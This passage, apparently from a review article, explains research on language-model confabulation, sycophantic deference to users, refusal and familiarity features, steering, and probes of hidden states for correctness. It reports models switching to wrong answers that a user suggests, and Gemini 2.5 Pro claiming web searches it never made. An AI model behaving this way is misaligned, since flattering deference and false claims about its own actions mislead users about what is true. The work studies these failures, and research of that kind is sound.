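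Tran then made further attempts to correct the 81 errors that remained after the model was asked to answer again. Repeating the request until the fifth turn corrected two, and continuing to the tenth turn corrected one more. Asking the original question in a fresh chat corrected none. Giving the model an option to abstain also corrected none. The model abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly twice. Stating the right answer corrected between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing.

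Before running two replications, Tran fixed the models, messages and scoring. The finding would fail for a model if any message that did not contain an answer corrected at least 15% of that model's persistent errors.

| Model | Persistent errors | Ask again | Fresh chat | Option to abstain | "I don't know" message | State the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, first set | 81 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 78% |
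| Qwen2.5-7B, larger set | 230 | 3% | 5% | 0% | 3% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 160 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 9% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 139 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 92% |

(All figures are for the third turn.)

When the follow-up message didn't supply an answer, the correction rate stayed below 15%. In a later test on about 300 new errors per model, Tran could rule out a true rate of 15% or more for all of these messages except "I don't know". However, the scoring credited some wrong answers, such as "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when Hopper was right. Mistral's rate fell from 72% to 55% when another model read the answers in full. Under a different scoring method, the "I don't know" message reached exactly 15% for Llama.

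These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who got the right answer from the model for most of its errors. But they needed only one success in many varied attempts, whereas Tran's standard setting always selected the most probable token, so asking the same question in a new chat was unlikely to produce a different answer. The 81 errors were therefore persistent in the sense that the model's preferred answer stayed wrong. Repeated sampling or a different wording might have corrected some of them.

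It is also unclear how much the successful repairs reveal about the model's knowledge. When the user simply stated an answer, the model switched from a right answer to a suggested wrong one 65% of the time, and from a wrong answer to a suggested right one 70% of the time. These similar rates suggest the model was deferring to the user more than recognising the truth. When the user also disagreed with the model's answer, the first rate fell to 25% and the second rose to 80%, so whether the suggestion was right did make a difference. Even then, the user had to supply the right answer, such as "Duluth", and so didn't need to get it from the model.

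### When the answer comes from a search

A document is a more realistic source of help. Tran used a standard keyword-matching method to rank sentences from web pages and Wikipedia articles supplied with the trivia questions, and showed one sentence to each of four models. The models corrected 22–27% of the persistent errors when shown the top-ranked sentence, and 67–76% when shown the highest-ranked sentence that contained the right answer. When shown the highest-ranked sentence without the answer, they corrected 2–12%, or up to 16% when another model scored the replies.

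Irrelevant evidence also led models to abandon correct answers. After seeing a sentence that didn't contain the correct answer, three of the models kept only 65–78% of the correct answers they had previously repeated, and the fourth kept 30%. Showing only sentences that contain the correct answer would guard against this, but it requires knowing that answer. A later test used a filter that looked for the model's own answer instead. This corrected only 2–12% of errors, as one would expect if the model's own answer is usually the mistake.

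Questioning can therefore reveal that an answer is unstable, and sometimes the model can give the right one, as it did for Hillary Clinton's birthplace. But if the model repeats an error when asked directly, it usually needs outside information to correct it.

### Do confidence signals follow the truth during questioning?

Tran also measured how the models' confidence changed between turns, in part with a probe trained on the first answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose both when a wrong answer became right and when it stayed wrong. If the probe tracked truth, its reading should have stayed low in the second case. Instead, on questions outside the probe's training data, the reading for answers that stayed wrong rose by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the model answered again. The probe seemed to track whether the model was keeping its answer, or at least what it had settled on,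 rather than whether the answer was true.

This result did not generalise well. In Llama 3 8B the reading rose less, by 0.20. In Qwen2-7B the rise was too small to distinguish from zero, and in Mistral 7B and Phi-4 the reading fell. In Qwen2.5-14B it fell when the user asked again and rose when the user agreed. The evidence is also only correlational, and Tran turned to these comparisons after an earlier set of hypotheses had failed.

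The choice of signal also affects how well errors can be detected. After a user had pressed a wrong answer on Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65. On the same conversations, the AUROC of P(True), which is measured by asking the model whether its current answer is true, stayed at about 0.86.

### Are reasoning models different?

Tran tested no model above 32 billion weights and never asked the models to reason step by step. Such reasoning could make a large difference, since models in Calderon and colleagues' study used it to recover many facts they could not recall directly. A small model's failure to correct itself in one short reply is therefore weak evidence that a current reasoning model could not correct itself.

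Reasoning doesn't make self-checks reliable, though. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), reasoning models often expressed a different level of confidence in their reasoning than in their answers. On about 40% of the questions in one part of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to have searched the web when it had not. A user who asks a model how it knows something may therefore get another made-up claim in support of the first. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared two pairs of models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and found that agreement between repeated answers was a worse guide to whether an answer was right when reasoning was switched on.

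Newer models usually keep correct answers about well-known facts when a user disputes them. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. A simulated user insisted on a wrong answer for three turns. The models accepted it by the end in 1.3% of conversations about common or clinical facts and 29.7% of those about hard logic puzzles. Most of the puzzle concessions came from models that couldn't solve the puzzle to begin with. At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna never gave in on the hard puzzles, compared with 19.2% and 12.5% of conversations without reasoning.

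This is a clear improvement on the models that Laban and colleagues tested, but it only shows resistance to false corrections. When a question had a known answer, the simulated user always argued for a wrong answer, so a model that rejected every correction, including true ones, would also have scored 0%.

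## What happens inside a model when it makes something up?

Questioning a model shows how its answers vary, but not how it produces them. Researchers with access to the weights can block or alter part of the computation and see whether the answer changes. They have learned in fair detail how small models recall a fact and what makes them decline to answer, but have found much less that is specific to making up an answer.

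### How a model recalls a fact

Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. Attention copies information from the hidden states of earlier tokens into those of later ones. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's hidden state separately. The model computes the next token from the hidden state at the last position, so information about a person named earlier in the sentence can reach the answer only through attention.

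Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this route in two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 sentences per model, all of which the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). Recall took three steps:

1. In the early layers, the feed-forward networks add related information to the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name. For "Joe Montana", words such as "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired" become readable there.
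2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state.

To test the route, the researchers blocked information from particular words from reaching the last position. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words had its effect in earlier layers, where it cut the probability by 35–45%. The researchers also translated the subject's hidden state into its 50 most probable tokens and measured what share of them occurred in Wikipedia passages about that subject. The share reached nearly 50% in the later layers, compared with 4–12% for the average of the name's tokens before any layer had processed them.

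Geva and colleagues observed the third step in about 70% of the predictions, so a model can also produce a fact without it. How much each component contributes also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward networks in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen models rely more on attention.

For Edith Halvorsen, the early layers might add "engineer", "bridge" and "Minnesota", and "was born in" would then indicate that the answer is a place. If the weights link her to Duluth, the upper layers can extract that city. If they don't, the model still computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some city will have the highest. None of the three steps returns an empty result. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments covered only correct answers, but it suggests that a model needs another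 mechanism to decline to answer.

### How a model registers that a name is unfamiliar

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find part of that mechanism. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Each feature is a fixed direction in the space of hidden states, and many have a recognisable meaning.

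In "Do I Know This Entity?", researchers asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features inside the models that were active almost exclusively on one group, and found some that worked for all four kinds of name. One is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the made-up names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also more active on 283 song titles released after the models' training.

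When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and also declined one about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer write to that feature's direction, it refused much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

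The features also affect recall. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced the extracting heads' attention to the name, even when the name was famous, while strengthening the known-name feature increased it. Ferrando and colleagues had found both features in the base model, before chat training. Developers trained the chat version to decline some questions, and this training seems to have connected refusal to the existing features.

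The model's answers about what it knows reflect this signal poorly. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the features shifted the answer only slightly in the expected direction.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises research by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that model, a circuit that produces "can't answer" responses is active by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. The researchers suggest that many hallucinations occur when these features wrongly suppress the circuit.

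A model can also decline a question that it is able to answer. In an example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a model correctly answered a question about the square root of 27, but when playing a preschool child, it called the question a problem for grown-ups. The role made its "I don't know" features more active.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

Suppose the training data contains dozens of articles about Halvorsen's bridges, none of which mentions her birthplace. Her name then activates the known-name features, which suppress the refusal and direct more attention to the name. The extracting heads retrieve plenty of information about Minnesota but no birthplace, and the model outputs Minneapolis. The familiarity signal is accurate, since the model has a good deal of information about her, but it doesn't show whether the model has the particular fact the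 user wants.

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured how far familiarity and accuracy can diverge. He tested four Polish Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Before each model began its answer, he measured how concentrated its internal activity was in a few units. The better of two such measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95–1.00 at every model size. Name length can't explain this, because the number of tokens in an athlete's name gave an AUROC of only 0.61–0.68.

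He then collected five answers from each model about every athlete. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed.

| Model size (weights) | Famous athletes fully correct, strict grading (of 42) | Famous athletes fully correct, lenient grading (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The strict grading is harsh, partly because it could fail answers cut off by the length limit. But even under lenient grading, the smallest model was fully reliable on only six athletes, although its internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

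The signal also had almost no effect on whether the models answered. They declined twice in 2,520 responses about famous, obscure and invented athletes, and both refusals came from the largest model. A model can therefore contain a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer.

Among the famous athletes, the concentration measures separated right answers from wrong ones no better than a simple measure of uncertainty about the first token. A trained probe reached 0.93 on the largest model, but the results varied too much between models and grading standards to establish that it works.

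Ferrando and colleagues had slightly more success with a different feature, which they chose because it was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In an older Gemma chat model, it distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It also activates on ordinary sentences about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

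### Steering a model away from inventions

Ardoin and colleagues define confabulation as inventing facts about unknown entities. They looked for a single direction in a model's hidden states that would distinguish confabulation from factual recall. They wrote 1,510 prompts about real and made-up things in eight categories, including proteins, airports, celebrities and legal questions. Then they recorded the hidden states of Llama 3 8B at a middle layer, just before the first token of the answer.

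Each hidden state contained 4,096 numbers. A method called sparse principal component analysis reduced these to two, each calculated from a limited selection of the originals, and a simple classifier used the two numbers to separate real from made-up entities. After training on seven categories, the classifier correctly labelled 92–100% of the prompts in the eighth. Results varied more when it trained on only one category. Training on celebrity prompts gave 96% accuracy on the other categories, airport prompts 74%, and medical prompts 51%, which is about chance.

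A control showed that a familiar name alone was not enough for the classifier to work. Its accuracy on the other categories was 90–94% when the question was about a celebrity's life, but fell to 50% when the question was about the last letter of the same celebrity's name. The signal seems to appear when the model needs to recall something about the name.

They then added multiples of the direction to the hidden states during generation, a technique called steering. When asked about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which doesn't exist, the unmodified model listed headaches and facial pain. When steered towards factual recall, it replied that there was no such disorder. A direction taken from the celebrity prompts also reduced made-up answers in the other categories. Moderate steering left most answers about real entities unchanged, but strong steering made the model deny knowledge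 of real things and sometimes produce incoherent text.

The experiment compared real entities with made-up ones, not true answers with false ones, so its results reveal less about truth than they may seem to. One of the model's answers about real airports gives Hangzhou more than 1.5 million passengers a day, about five times as many as the world's busiest airport handles. A classifier that put this prompt in the "factual recall" group would be right by the experiment's standard, even though the figure is false. Steering only made the model more likely to decline, since there were no hidden facts about the made-up entities to recover.

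### Does the probe read the model or the question?

A probe may predict errors from clues in the question alone. If a model's training data ends in 2024, it will usually fail on questions about 2025, so a probe could predict many of its errors just by detecting the year.

Kazei (2026) studied this problem in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, using 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema: 143 about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and 488 about events meant to fall after the training data ended. The obscure questions were included so that the questions about older facts wouldn't all be easy. One obscure question was who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, confidently named someone else.

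Kazei counts any wrong answer that isn't a refusal as a confabulation, a broader definition than the four technical ones above. By this count, Qwen3-1.7B gave 235 correct answers, 147 refusals and 402 confabulations. All 147 refusals were to questions about recent events. The model got 102 of the 153 obscure questions wrong and declined none of them. A question about Halvorsen's birthplace would count as obscure.

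The probe read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. Kazei compared it with four classifiers that did not use hidden states. One used the words of the question, and another used simple properties such as its length and whether it mentioned a year. The third also used the subject area, and the fourth used how difficult the question was supposed to be. Only the probe's lead over the best of these four counted as evidence about the model. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were as follows.

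| What the classifier had to predict | Best classifier without hidden states | Probe | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or confabulation, all questions | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or confabulation, recent events only | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |
| Right or not, all questions | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Right or not, older facts only | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Right or not, obscure facts only | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

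Nearly all of the 82.4% accuracy in predicting correctness could be achieved without looking inside the model, and the differences were within the variation between test runs. The hidden state did add information for predicting refusals.

The probe's lead in predicting refusals was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 points in Llama 3.2 3B, too small to distinguish from noise. Llama declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, so there was little variation for a probe to predict. On two other sets of questions, where Llama's behaviour was less uniform, a probe for refusals beat the best text classifier by 18 and 25 points.

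### What happens when researchers push the refusal direction

To test whether Qwen3-1.7B uses the refusal signal, Kazei either added the probe's direction to the hidden state or subtracted it, once, just before the first token of the answer. Each change was about as large as the hidden state itself. The next table shows the effect on 30 questions from each group.

| Original response | What Kazei measured | Pushed away from refusal | No push | Pushed towards refusal |
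|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| | Is a refusal as a whole | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | Is still a refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| | Becomes a confabulation | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | Is still correct | 93% | 100% | 57% |

Pushing the hidden state in the direction of refusal made nearly every confabulation open like a refusal, typically with "As", the first word of "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". But the model went on to decline the question in fewer than a third of cases, and answered it anyway in the rest. Forcing the model to begin with a refusal's first word, without changing the hidden state, also produced refusals about a third of the time. The direction therefore seems to control how the answer begins, and ordinary text generation determines the rest.

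Pushing the opposite way, away from refusal, tests the recovery proposal more directly. This turned 77% of the refusals into confabulations, and most of the rest remained refusals. If the refusals had been concealing correct answers, the push should have brought those answers out. Almost all of the originally correct answers stayed correct under this push, but only 57% did when pushed towards refusal, so the direction can affect correct answers too.

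In Gemma 2 2B, pushes no larger than the hidden state turned 30–40% of confabulations into refusals, compared with 3–20% for pushes in random directions. A much larger push turned 87% into refusals, but a push that large can disrupt the model in other ways. Llama 3.2 3B produced only 12 confabulations about recent events, too few for a clear test.

Kazei also used a sparse autoencoder to search 32,768 features of Qwen3-1.7B for a sign of confabulation. One feature, linked to the opening word "As", was active in every refusal and in 49% of the confabulations. Strengthening it made the model favour a refusal opening on all 30 confabulations tested. Kazei found no comparable feature for confabulation. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected the topic, phrasing or format of an attempted answer. The autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states, so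 it could have missed a confabulation feature.

Kazei concludes that when Qwen3-1.7B confabulates, it is answering as it normally does but lacks the fact. The model answers by default and declines only when it detects a particular signal, apparently a cue that the question concerns recent events. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, and a signal that the subject is familiar suppresses that default. Both models can therefore make things up confidently, but the fixes would differ. Developers of a model like Qwen3-1.7B would have to make the signal for declining also respond to obscure facts, whereas the problem in a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku is that the familiarity signal suppresses refusal too readily.

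### Why a model need not represent whether it is right

Kazei attributes the difference between the two kinds of probe to what the model has to compute. The model has to decide whether to answer, and the late hidden state is part of the computation that produces this decision, so it must contain some trace of it. Correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, and the model need not represent that relation.

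Suppose two worlds have exactly the same training text, none of which gives Halvorsen's birthplace, but she was born in Duluth in one and in Minneapolis in the other. A model trained in either world would have the same weights, pass through the same hidden states and output Minneapolis. The answer would be false in the first world and true in the second, and no probe could tell the two cases apart.

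A probe can still predict correctness if something inside the model correlates with it, as familiarity often does. Researchers have to measure the strength of that correlation for each model, and the result can depend on who grades the answers. When a research tool based on Google's Gemini checked the Qwen3-1.7B answers with web searches, the refusal probe's lead over the classifier that used only the question's words fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's lead rose from 6.0 to 9.8. That was the weakest of the four comparisons for correctness, but the change makes the contrast between the two probes less certain than it appeared from the original figures. A later automated check of the 400 unverified reference answers flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise, and another 43 questions as ambiguous.

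The probe had a larger advantage over text classifiers in Llama 3.2 3B. Kazei tested the model on two established sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, using samples in which half of the answers were correct. The correctness probe beat the best text classifier by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Llama declined to answer many of these questions, so the probe might have been detecting refusals, but with refusals excluded it still led by 20.8 and 17.7 points.

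In Llama, the signal also carried over to new questions. When Kazei trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, the probe kept on average 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label. The probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B did worse on average than always guessing that label.

Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B, a larger model than this Llama, gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei favors the explanation that one stage of Llama 3's training taught it to decline questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. This training would give the model a use for an internal estimate of correctness, because its decision to answer would depend partly on whether the answer was likely to be right. Testing the explanation would require training the same model with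 and without that stage, which Kazei did not do.

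## Do hidden states hold more truth than the answer does?

Several studies report that models often output a wrong answer even though their hidden states contain enough information to identify the right one. Others find that much of the hidden states' advantage disappears when they are compared with everything available in the output. In Kazei's tests, information in the question alone accounted for most of a probe's success on Qwen3-1.7B, but not on Llama 3.2 3B.

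### How to build a correctness probe

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) built correctness probes in the usual way. They labelled a model's answers as correct or incorrect, trained a linear classifier on the hidden states, and tested it on new questions. They let the models answer freely and left out refusals.

Such a classifier typically computes

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

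where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h), w·h is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until right answers tend to score close to 1 and wrong ones close to 0. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers gives the classifier 4,097 values to adjust, enough to fit many accidental patterns in the training questions. That is why only the results on new questions count.

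It matters a good deal which word the hidden state is taken from. If a model answers "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", earlier studies would typically have taken the hidden state at the last word of the question or of the answer. Orgad and colleagues took it at "Hartford", the part that determines whether the answer is right. They used a language model to pick out such words. At the end of the question the model has not yet produced an answer, so the hidden state there can show at most how likely the model is to get the question right. It can't distinguish one sampled answer from another.

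They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on ten sets of questions. These are the AUROCs for the two chat models on trivia and maths word problems.

| Signal | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True), exact-answer version | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
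| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer scores highest in every column, but on trivia it leads the token scores by 0.10 for Mistral and only 0.04 for Llama. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, before chat training, the probe and the lowest token probability within the exact answer both scored 0.82 on trivia.

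Orgad and colleagues also asked each trivia question 30 times and trained probes to predict, from the hidden states for a single answer, what pattern the 30 answers would form. The probes were good at predicting scattered guessing, where a model gave more than ten different answers (0.84–0.90), but much worse at predicting consistent error, where it repeated the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59–0.67).

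### Choosing between answers to one question

To check that their probe wasn't merely recognising hard questions, Orgad and colleagues also used it to choose among the 30 answers to the same question. For example, when they asked Mistral which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once. A probe that scored Blaenavon highest would pick the right answer here, whereas taking the most common answer would not.

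Using a probe to choose among Mistral's answers improved accuracy on all three sets of questions tested. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including those the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. This partly reflects how the questions were grouped. If a model usually gets a question wrong, its most common answer is almost certain to be wrong, so choosing another way can hardly lower accuracy. On trivia questions that the model usually got right, there was hardly any gain.

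Gekhman and colleagues' pairwise measure also compares answers to a single question. It is the share of right–wrong pairs that a score ranks correctly. The invented scores below, for answers about Edith Halvorsen's birthplace, show how a probe can beat the model's output on this measure.

| Candidate | Right? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duluth, Minnesota | Yes | 1% | 0.7 |
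| Duluth | Yes | 5% | 0.4 |
| Minneapolis | No | 30% | 0.5 |
| St. Paul | No | 12% | 0.3 |
| Chicago | No | 8% | 0.1 |

Two right candidates and three wrong ones make six pairs. The probe ranks five correctly, failing only on "Duluth" against "Minneapolis", so the model's knowledge by this measure is 5/6, or 0.83. The output probabilities rank none correctly and score 0.

Gekhman and colleagues used 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors, because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model grade them, and added the reference answer if the sample didn't include it. They compared the probe with the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

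No person, product or company appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the probe could not learn the answers themselves. The researchers also trained it mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, because the hidden states for a fact the model doesn't know might contain nothing that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

The probe ranked answers better than the best output score in all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of question. Its average relative advantage was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, for example. The advantage was 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test with 200 answers per question, it was 12.5% for Qwen3-32B.

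P(True) was the best output score throughout, which is why Llama's gap is so small. The probe's lead over Llama's other two output scores was much larger. Asking a model to judge an answer therefore reveals some of the information that seems hidden when it generates one.

### Right answers that the model never gives

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions. The figure fell to 7.2% when they also required the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%.

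These cases are the most striking evidence for hidden knowledge, but luck could account for some of them. They make up about 16% of the questions for which the model never produced a right answer. A random ranking would put the right answer first about 17% of the time if there were five wrong candidates, but only about 2% of the time if there were 50. In a thousand attempts to name an obscure person's spouse, the model may well give dozens of names, but it gave only four different wrong answers to the question about the Volvo B58.

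Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often each way of choosing an answer led to the right one.

| How they chose the answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most common of the sampled answers | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest output probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
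| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the right answer added if missing | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| A perfect choice among the sampled answers | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

Choosing answers with the probe raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%, but required generating and scoring 1,000 answers. The probe's accuracy was 1.4 points higher than that of choosing the answer with the highest output probability. The sample contained a right answer for about 44% of the questions, and the probe failed to pick it for nearly half of those questions.

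Gemma had the largest gap in the pairwise measure but gained only one point. Both results can hold because the pairwise measure is the share of wrong answers ranked below the right one, whereas a user benefits only if the right answer ranks first. A right answer ranked above 95 of 100 wrong candidates scores 0.95, even though the top-ranked answer is wrong.

### Estimating economic statistics

In *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) made a similar comparison for numbers. They gave models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the hidden state at the last token. For each statistic, they trained a linear model to predict the true number from the hidden state, then compared its predictions with the numbers the language model wrote. Their data covered US counties, European regions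 and districts, and companies listed in the United States. They never split a state's counties between training and test data, so the linear model could not learn about a county from others in its state.

They scored the estimates by rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the counties in the correct order and about 0 if their order is unrelated to the correct one. For Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights, estimates from the hidden states scored 0.16 higher on average than the written answers on county and company statistics.

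The hidden states' advantage depended on how common the statistic was. For population and unemployment, the written answers were as good or better, and Llama 3 8B reproduced the exact population of many counties. For obscure statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the model repeatedly wrote the same few numbers, while estimates from the hidden states were much better. With only fifty labelled examples, the linear model gave better estimates than the written answers for nearly all of the statistics.

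Reasoning did not consistently close the gap. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with eight for the ordinary model it is based on. It did much better on the three county statistics that the ordinary model handled worst, but not on every one it was tested on. The linear model, using the ordinary model's hidden states, still did better than both on most statistics.

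The language model probably hadn't memorised the mortgage figures, since the linear model didn't reproduce exact values. Buckmann and colleagues suggest that a language model may contain general information about a county's economy even if the exact figure never appeared in its training data. A test with a shorter prompt, which named only the county or company and not the statistic, supports this. The shorter prompt worked as well as the longer one for most company statistics, and somewhat less well for regional ones. The hidden states evidently contain plenty of information about a place or company, and the linear model learns from the labelled examples how to turn that information into an estimate.

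The labels explain only part of the improvement, however. Buckmann and colleagues also trained a small neural network without any true values for the statistic in question. They gave it true values for other statistics, together with the language model's own written answers for the missing one. Its estimates beat those answers by 7.2 percentage points on average. When it was trained without them, it usually did worse than the written answers.

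### Better judgement or a better cut-off?

*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) gave an early reason for caution. It compared probes with the outputs of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on questions with two possible answers.

| Questions | GPT2-XL, output | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, output | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
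| CREAK (true and false statements) | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The probes were more accurate in every comparison, by about one point to more than 20. But *Cognitive Dissonance* attributes much of this to calibration. A probe can be more accurate than the model without confidently identifying any false statements. Suppose a model gives each of 100 statements a 90% probability of being true, but only 45 are true. A probe that gives each statement a 45% probability will classify them all as false and get 55 right, compared with the model's 45. The probe is more accurate because it corrects for the model's overconfidence, even though it gives true and false statements the same score.

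On BoolQ and SciQ, there were few cases where the probe and the output confidently disagreed and the probe was right. Such cases would have been frequent if probes simply detected truths that the outputs misstated. They were more common on CREAK, but so were errors by the probe. In four of the six comparisons, a weighted average of the probe and the output did better than the probe alone, so the output contained useful information that the probe did not capture.

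In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether conclusions followed from sets of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, but the model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, even for logical structures absent from the probe's training data. A single number accounted for most of the gap between the probe and the model's answers.

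This looks like a clear case of hidden knowledge. But before choosing a word, a model computes a raw score for every token, and these scores already contained most of the information. The model outputs "yes" if

score("yes") − score("no") > 0.

The difference was above zero for every conclusion but tended to be larger for valid ones (AUROC 0.89). When Villuri and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0 to about 2.9, accuracy rose to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it shifted the differences so that about half fell below zero.

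In larger models of the same family, the probe had little to add.

| Model size (weights) | Accuracy when limited to yes or no | AUROC of the score difference | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The probe kept a small advantage. On the 82 questions that the 4-billion-weight model got wrong, it gave the right verdict 63% of the time. But probes found almost nothing when the model hadn't worked out the answer. In another task, where the smallest model had to judge where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid, the probe's AUROC was 0.58, close to chance.

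Logic puzzles differ from factual recall because the premises contain everything the model needs. The lesson for the recovery proposal is that a wrong answer alone doesn't show that information is hidden. An investigator should first look at the output probabilities and adjust the cut-off.

When Villuri and colleagues let models write out their own conclusions, a reader could spot many of the errors from the text alone, because the wrong answers were often fragments or half-finished conclusions. Ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted errors better than a probe of the 4-billion-parameter model did, by 12–13 points of AUROC.

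### How much do hidden states add?

A probe may do well by itself and still add little to information that is easier to obtain. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) therefore measured how much error detection improved when they added hidden states to a strong baseline. The baseline combined the answer's content and format, the question, the token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated answers.

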